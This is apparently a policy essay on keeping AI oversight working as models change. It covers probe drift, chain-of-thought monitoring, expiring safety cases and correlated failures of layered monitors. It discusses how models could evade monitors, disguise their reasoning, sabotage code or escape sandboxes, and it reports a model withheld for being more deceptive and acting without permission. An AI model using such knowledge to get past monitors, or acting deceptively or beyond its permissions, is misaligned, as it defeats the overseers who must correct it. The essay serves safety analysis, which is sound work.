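A probe can also fail when the architecture stays the same. Further training changes a model's weights and may shift the pattern a probe detects, which is called representational drift. If the direction that represents a concept turns away from the probe by an angle θ, and nothing else changes, the probe's signal falls to cos θ of its original strength. That is 87 percent at 30 degrees, 50 percent at 60 degrees, and zero at 90 degrees.

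In May 2026, Taylor listed drift among the things researchers should measure, especially whether concepts change during reinforcement learning and whether this makes it harder to build effective white-box tools afterwards. A developer could check both by keeping a fixed set of labelled examples and using it to test an old probe and a newly trained one on each saved version of the model.

| Old probe | New probe | Likely meaning |
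|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Little drift |
| Fails | Works | The concept has moved, and retraining solves the problem |
| Fails | Fails | The concept has gone, or a linear probe can no longer find it |

The middle result means the method needs maintenance, but the last would make it unusable. The check is limited by its need for reliable labels. Researchers can easily label facts about capital cities, but they have few confirmed examples of a model deceiving people on its own initiative.

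### From chat models to reasoning models

The move from chat models to reasoning models is a useful test of what carries over because it has already happened. In mid-2023, according to Pachocki, OpenAI saw the first results that convinced it to scale up reasoning training. Some of the controls that developers and governments had used for chat models carried over much better than others.

| Control | With reasoning models |
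|---|---|
| Training on people's preferences | Survived, though AI now does most of the grading and gaps in coverage still cause failures |
| Linear probes | Survived, since most reasoning models are still transformers |
| Reviewing final answers | Survived, but usually reveals much less than the reasoning does |
| Low quiz scores as evidence of safety | Weakened as models approached expert scores |
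| Training-compute thresholds | Weakened because reasoning training added a lot of ability for little compute |
| Reading the chain of thought | Became far more useful |

The last row is the most surprising, because what earlier chat models wrote when asked to think out loud deserved little trust. Pachocki says that advances in reasoning models made chain-of-thought monitoring possible, just as reinforcement learning from human feedback had been key to training the first AI assistants. In both cases, progress on safety was closely tied to progress in AI generally.

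A change in training made the chain of thought a new signal for monitoring. Somebody planning oversight for unknown future systems in early 2023 would probably not have predicted this, nor would somebody who was only improving the tests for chat models. OpenAI, which was building the new systems, says it understood the potential of monitoring while it developed them. When it released o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly so that nobody would later feel pressure to train the text to look good, but also to stop competitors from copying the model. Keeping the signal useful therefore took a deliberate decision at the start.

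This history supports working closely with each new kind of system as it appears. It gives weaker support for expecting the next change to be as favorable to oversight. The transition kept the transformer, so it was an easy test for white-box methods. Within about two years of o1-preview's release, OpenAI also reported that the new signal had weakened.

### Tools, procedures and knowledge of failures

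Specific tools are the least likely to carry over. A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, so they don't work on another model, even if both represent the same concept. Attention maps can't be produced for a model without attention. Developers should expect to replace tools like these regularly and budget for it.

A procedure for building tools lasts longer than the tools themselves. Paulo and colleagues couldn't reuse a transformer's probes on Mamba, but they could use the same five steps with much the same code. The procedure in the Alice and Bob experiment can also outlast a design. Researchers deliberately give a model a fault and then check whether their methods find it. Taylor recommends creating such models, which researchers call "model organisms", for each way oversight might degrade. These procedures still require such things as labelled examples and access to internal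 states, and a new design or owner could make either unavailable.

Knowledge of how failures occur seems the most likely to carry over, because failures often depend more on training and incentives than on architecture. A system rewarded by a flawed scoring process may learn to exploit the flaws, whether it is a transformer or a recurrent model. Training a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning can make that reasoning less honest. Overseers can use this knowledge to decide what to look for, but they still need a way to detect it, and the knowledge can't cover failures that no present system can produce.

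Developers could partly test what carries over before they commit to a new design by training a small model of the new type, giving it known faults, and checking whether their existing procedures still produce tools that catch them. Success would be only modest evidence that the procedures will work at full size, because a small model may lack the abilities that would make a fault hard to find in a larger one. A failure would be much more informative, and the developer would learn of it before paying for the large training run.

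## Safety arguments that state their assumptions and expire

When a developer finds that a monitor no longer works on a new design, it has to identify which of its safety claims relied on that monitor. This is easier if the developer has written a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### How a safety case works

Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning, since a model can cause harm before release.

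A safety case has four parts. Suppose an engineer has to show that a lift is safe:

- The claim is that the lift can safely carry ten people.
- The evidence is a test in which the cable held 3,000 kilograms.
- The argument is that ten people weigh less than 1,000 kilograms, so the cable is at least three times as strong as it needs to be.
- The assumptions are that the cable hasn't corroded since the test and that nobody will use the lift for heavy machinery.

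If the building's owner starts moving machinery in the lift, the test result is as accurate as before but no longer supports the claim. Similarly, METR's judgment that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed low risk would have stopped applying if the architecture had changed.

To make a safety case expire, the developer gives each assumption an indicator that someone measures regularly, a level that triggers a review, and a person who has to act. A missing or outdated measurement should count as a failure. The safety conclusion lapses unless someone shows that its assumptions still hold, whereas people usually accept such a conclusion until someone disproves it. When a case lapses, the developer has lost its stated reason for thinking the system safe, although this doesn't prove that the system is dangerous. The developer must then stop the use the case covered, switch to a fallback it has already justified,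 or write a new case.

### The assumptions behind a failed test

Developers often argue that a model is safe because it couldn't do dangerous tasks when testers asked it to. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists ten assumptions that this kind of argument needs, three about existing models and seven about future ones. The table combines those that overlap.

| Assumption | Can developers justify it? |
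|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant threat | Possibly for misuse of existing models, but not yet for future ones; much harder if a model acts on its own |
| A model that fails the test task can't do the dangerous task | Possibly for misuse; unclear if a model acts on its own |
| Testers have brought out the model's full ability | Possibly for misuse; unclear if a model acts on its own |
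| Certain easier abilities always appear before the dangerous one | Not rigorously |
| The gap between them is large enough for tests to catch | No |
| Evaluators know about everything that makes models more capable | Feasible if developers have to report it honestly |
| Evaluators can forecast abilities accurately | Not until they have a track record |

The second assumption, which is easy to overlook, is that a model needs the tested skill to cause the harm. If it doesn't, its failure on the test isn't reassuring. For example, a model that can't write a program to break into a company's network might still get in by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

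Architecture matters most for the sixth assumption. Barnett and Thiergart want evaluators to track architectural changes, data quality and training methods as well as compute. They propose that developers publish each assumption with its justification, leaving out details that would help attackers, and that outside experts review them. Regulators could stop development if tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the reviewers found the justifications inadequate. Evaluators would still run tests whose assumptions nobody could justify, but developers couldn't use the results to argue that a model was safe.

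For high-risk systems, the reviewers would have to judge it very likely that all the assumptions hold, which is a demanding standard for a long list. If ten independent assumptions each had a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. To be 95 percent sure of the whole list, a developer would need to be about 99.5 percent sure of each assumption. Related assumptions tend to hold or fail together, which would raise the chance that all ten were true above 60 percent, but never above 95 percent.

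A regulator who applied this standard today might have to stop frontier development, because Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't yet justify several of the assumptions. To avoid this, the regulator could accept some plausible but unproven assumptions for a limited time, provided that somebody watches for signs of failure.

### Watching and projecting assumptions

In AISI's *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues also recommend that developers state which properties of a model their safety claims rely on, measure those properties, and project whether they will last, so that safety arguments do not "silently expire". These properties include how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, how far its internal representations drift, and how well it can evade monitors.

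Taylor and colleagues also recommend using a variety of existing methods, since that could probably have prevented some past failures. They want more research on methods that could replace current ones if those weaken, such as honesty training, white-box tools and better monitoring of actions. Most of these are still immature, so a developer can't name one as its fallback just because it looks promising.

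### A worked case

Suppose a developer wants to use a new model as an agent on its internal code. The developer claims that a monitor reading the model's reasoning will catch at least 90 percent of attempts to sabotage the code or escape the sandbox, in time to prevent serious harm. It argues that serious attempts take a lot of planning, that the model has to write this planning down, that the monitor can recognise it, and that staff will respond quickly. The evidence comes from staged tests in which the developer gets models to misbehave and counts how often the monitor flags them.

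The levels in the table are illustrative. A real developer would have to justify each of them.

| Assumption | Indicator | Level that triggers review | Who acts | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't plan serious sabotage without writing | Time horizon without written reasoning | One hour | Head of safety | Allow only actions that staff can reverse |
| The written reasoning gives the monitor enough evidence | Share of staged attempts caught, at a fixed false-alarm rate | Below 90 percent | Head of safety | Have a person approve every risky action |
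| Training hasn't taught the model to disguise its reasoning | Records of what the graders could see | Any grader saw the reasoning | Research lead | Return to a version saved before this happened |
| Staff respond in time | Time from alert to decision | 30 minutes | Security team on call | Pause the agent automatically |

The one-hour level assumes that a skilled person would need at least eight hours to plan the sabotage. The developer needs a wide margin because a model will sometimes complete tasks much longer than its time horizon. GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes in AISI's test, which would put it about halfway to the level. However, that test used competition mathematics, and a developer would want one closer to sabotage.

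The developer can then project when the assumption will fail. If the horizon is h, the review level is L and the doubling time is d, the horizon will reach L after d × log₂(L/h). With an assumed doubling time of four months, Astra's successors would reach one hour in about 3.8 months, so the case should expire before then unless somebody measures again. But the horizon rose more than eightfold between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Another jump of that size would take it from half an hour to more than four hours in one release. The developer therefore has to measure each new model before using it, even if the case is not due to expire for months.

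The staged tests also need to include enough attempts. Suppose the developer runs 100 attempts and begins a review if the monitor catches fewer than 90. A monitor whose true catch rate is 95 percent will fail only about 1 percent of the time. But one with a true rate of 85 percent will pass about 10 percent of the time, so the developer should repeat the test or use more attempts.

OpenAI already uses a deadline of this kind for individual alerts, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless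 they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it covers.

This procedure puts the burden of proof in the right place, though a fast agent could do a lot of damage in an hour. It also works only if the monitor raises an alert. A monitor that can no longer follow a model's reasoning may stop raising alerts, and staff could easily take the silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Staged tests can show whether the monitor still detects problems, so the safety case needs them as well as an alert procedure.

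### Why layers need independent causes of failure

Developers rarely rely on only one safeguard. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes four layers of protection, designed so that if one fails, the others can prevent or limit the harm. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. Having several layers helps less if the same thing can defeat more than one of them.

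If two monitors each miss 10 percent of cases and their failures are independent, both miss the same case 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of the time. If instead a shared cause defeats both in 5 percent of cases, and they fail independently in the rest, the result is different. Each monitor still misses 10 percent overall, so its miss rate q in the other 95 percent of cases satisfies 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, and q is about 5.3 percent. Both monitors then miss 0.05 + 0.95q², or about 5.3 percent, of all cases. This is more than five times the rate with independent failures, although each monitor's own miss rate is unchanged.

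| Cases in which a shared cause defeats every monitor | Missed by two monitors | Missed by three monitors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 2.5 percent | 3.1 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 5 percent | 5.3 percent | 5.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |

With a shared cause at 5 percent, adding a third monitor barely lowers the joint miss rate. Cutting each monitor's miss rate from 10 to 8 percent without reducing the shared cause lowers the joint rate only from 5.3 to 5.1 percent. Halving the shared cause instead lowers it to 3.1 percent.

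A change of architecture can weaken several monitors at once. Suppose one monitor reads the chain of thought, another asks the model follow-up questions, and a third is a linear probe. The developer has tested all three on an ordinary transformer and found that they fail independently. It then switches to a model that does more of its reasoning internally. The first monitor now has less to read, and the second probably weakens too, because it also relies mostly on reasoning text. The old probe doesn't fit the new model's internal states. Because the switch affects all three monitors, the earlier finding of independence no longer applies.

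A sandbox or a requirement for human approval of certain actions is a better complement, because neither depends on knowing how the model reasons. But a more capable model could defeat these too. Taylor considers the dominant problem to be models' growing ability to subvert oversight and understand their own situation, which could affect every layer at once.

Developers can look for shared causes of failure by running two monitors on the same staged attempts. If each monitor misses 10 percent of 1,000 attempts and their failures are independent, about ten attempts should get past both. If 53 get past both, the monitors have a shared weakness. With only 100 attempts, the comparison would be between about one shared miss and about five, and chance could easily hide the difference. Taylor lists the correlation between monitoring methods among the subjects that most need research.

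### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

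OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier that month that the company already wrote safety cases before runs it expected to make a model meaningfully more capable. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he thought older safety frameworks had focused too much on finished models and too little on their development.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the guidelines. Developers should clean up training data and penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks. They should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders shouldn't see the chain of thought, and developers should store agents' transcripts in a form nobody can alter. An alert system should be able to pause a run automatically. The blocking thresholds and automatic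 pause come close to an expiry condition, because they commit the developer to a response before it knows the result.

The developer still relies on its own judgment to set the thresholds, decide whether the evidence is good enough, and approve the run. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the approvers are the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, all of whom work for the company. Under the guidelines, staff are also asked to write dissents in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company would need separate arguments before its staff or customers could use the model.

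Mowshowitz wants the board and technical staff to be able to block a run too. He also wants companies to record an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. These records would be useful for a safety case, because near misses are more common than disasters and can show earlier that an assumption is failing. He is uneasy about relying on lists of remaining risks. Developers can list only the risks they have thought of, which is the problem with Barnett and Thiergart's first assumption.

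Internal judgment can still have consequences. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that week because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. But the model was already finished, so the decision doesn't show that the company would stop an expensive training run because of a weak safety case.

Outside review would make the documents more credible. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own. He worries that companies could easily game any required report. Free Press Journal reported that Pachocki called in November for shared standards on red-teaming safety cases before a model's first use. Red-teamers try to break a safety case's argument, for instance by finding an unstated assumption.

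### Restricting the design

A developer can try to keep a safety argument's assumptions true by restricting how it builds the model. Taylor and colleagues recommend keeping reasoning and memory in text where possible, and keeping logs detailed enough to reproduce and investigate concerning behaviour. They also recommend keeping the most informative and fragile signals out of training.

Suppose a probe detects deception and the developer penalises the model whenever the probe raises an alarm. The model may become more honest, or it may learn to deceive in ways the probe misses. The alarms stop in both cases. If the developer has never trained against the chain of thought, it can read that text to find out which happened, as long as the text isn't likely to fail for the same reason as the probe. But by not training against the chain of thought, the developer gives up a signal it could have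 used to improve the model's behaviour.

Readable reasoning also takes extra compute, which can be expressed as a delay. Suppose a restriction makes a developer use 30 percent more compute to reach the same ability. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year (a rough estimate), the developer falls behind by log 1.3 / log 3 years, or about three months. If it needs twice as much compute, it falls behind by seven to eight months.

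Those delays are large compared with the gaps between companies. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On these figures, the 30 percent cost could erase a company's lead over its American rivals, and the twofold cost could use up most or all of the lead over Chinese models. The real cost is uncertain and may grow as other developers get better at training models to reason internally.

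A restriction that every leading developer followed would remove much of the disadvantage. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals have comparable standards (The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026)). To check each other's compliance, companies would have to let outsiders examine their architectures, and the design of a new model is among the secrets they would most want to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, but Mowshowitz says the evaluators haven't received all of it, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

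Restrictions can also become locked in. A law requiring models to reason in text might protect a useful signal for several years and then block a better design. If researchers developed a model that reasoned internally, and people could check its internal states more reliably than text, the law would still prohibit it. The law could also reduce investment in white-box methods, since companies would have less use for them.

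Legislators could reduce this risk by letting a developer drop the restriction once it shows, in tests that outsiders have reviewed, that another method catches at least as much misbehaviour. They shouldn't let the restriction lapse just because the text has become uninformative, since a company could then escape it by letting its monitoring decay. If the text does become uninformative, the company should have to justify continuing to use the model at all.

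A temporary restriction on vector memory in the most capable systems seems worth its modest drawbacks while the alternatives are immature. Allowing vector memory later is easier than removing it from products that already hold years of users' records in a form nobody can read. But the case for the restriction weakens quickly if major developers don't adopt it, because the most capable models may then be the ones it doesn't cover.

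### Pacing development until monitoring improves

Slower development would give researchers more time to build those alternatives. Pachocki's proposed limits, set partly by perplexity, would hold until monitoring reached a concrete milestone. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal on the company's behalf. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

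Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower progress. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Current models are far more informative, and he believes another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing of frontier development. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that a government agency could stop a training run as well as a release. Amodei prefers to block models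 that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards, because this gives companies a reason to make models safer, while a limit on compute would only slow them down.

The speed limit would require companies to wait before they use a new model for research on the next one. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Anthropic has started with 14 days, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker adds that safety research is exempt from the 14-day wait.

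Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that there will be six more generations of Claude once AI can fully build its successors. At 14 days each, the waits would total 84 days. Under the proposed law they would total 360 to 540 days, closer to the year or two that Amodei wants. These totals are upper limits, unless an agency extends the waits, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

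A fixed wait also ends whether or not anyone has learned to monitor the new model, while a milestone requires evidence that someone has. Anthropic's pretraining delay combines the two, since the company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but Anthropic makes that decision itself. The commitment would be stronger if Anthropic set the required result in advance, such as the share of staged sabotage that monitors must catch, and had outside evaluators run the test.

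Giving an agency the final decision creates other risks. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan makes the regulator a single point of failure and lets the leading companies shape rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Publishing the test and the required result would help, because outsiders could see whether the agency had applied its own standard. Publication wouldn't make the milestone easier to reach, though. Pachocki expects AI to help with monitoring research, but probably not fast enough to match the possible acceleration in pretraining. A developer that accepts such a limit may therefore have to wait much longer than six weeks.
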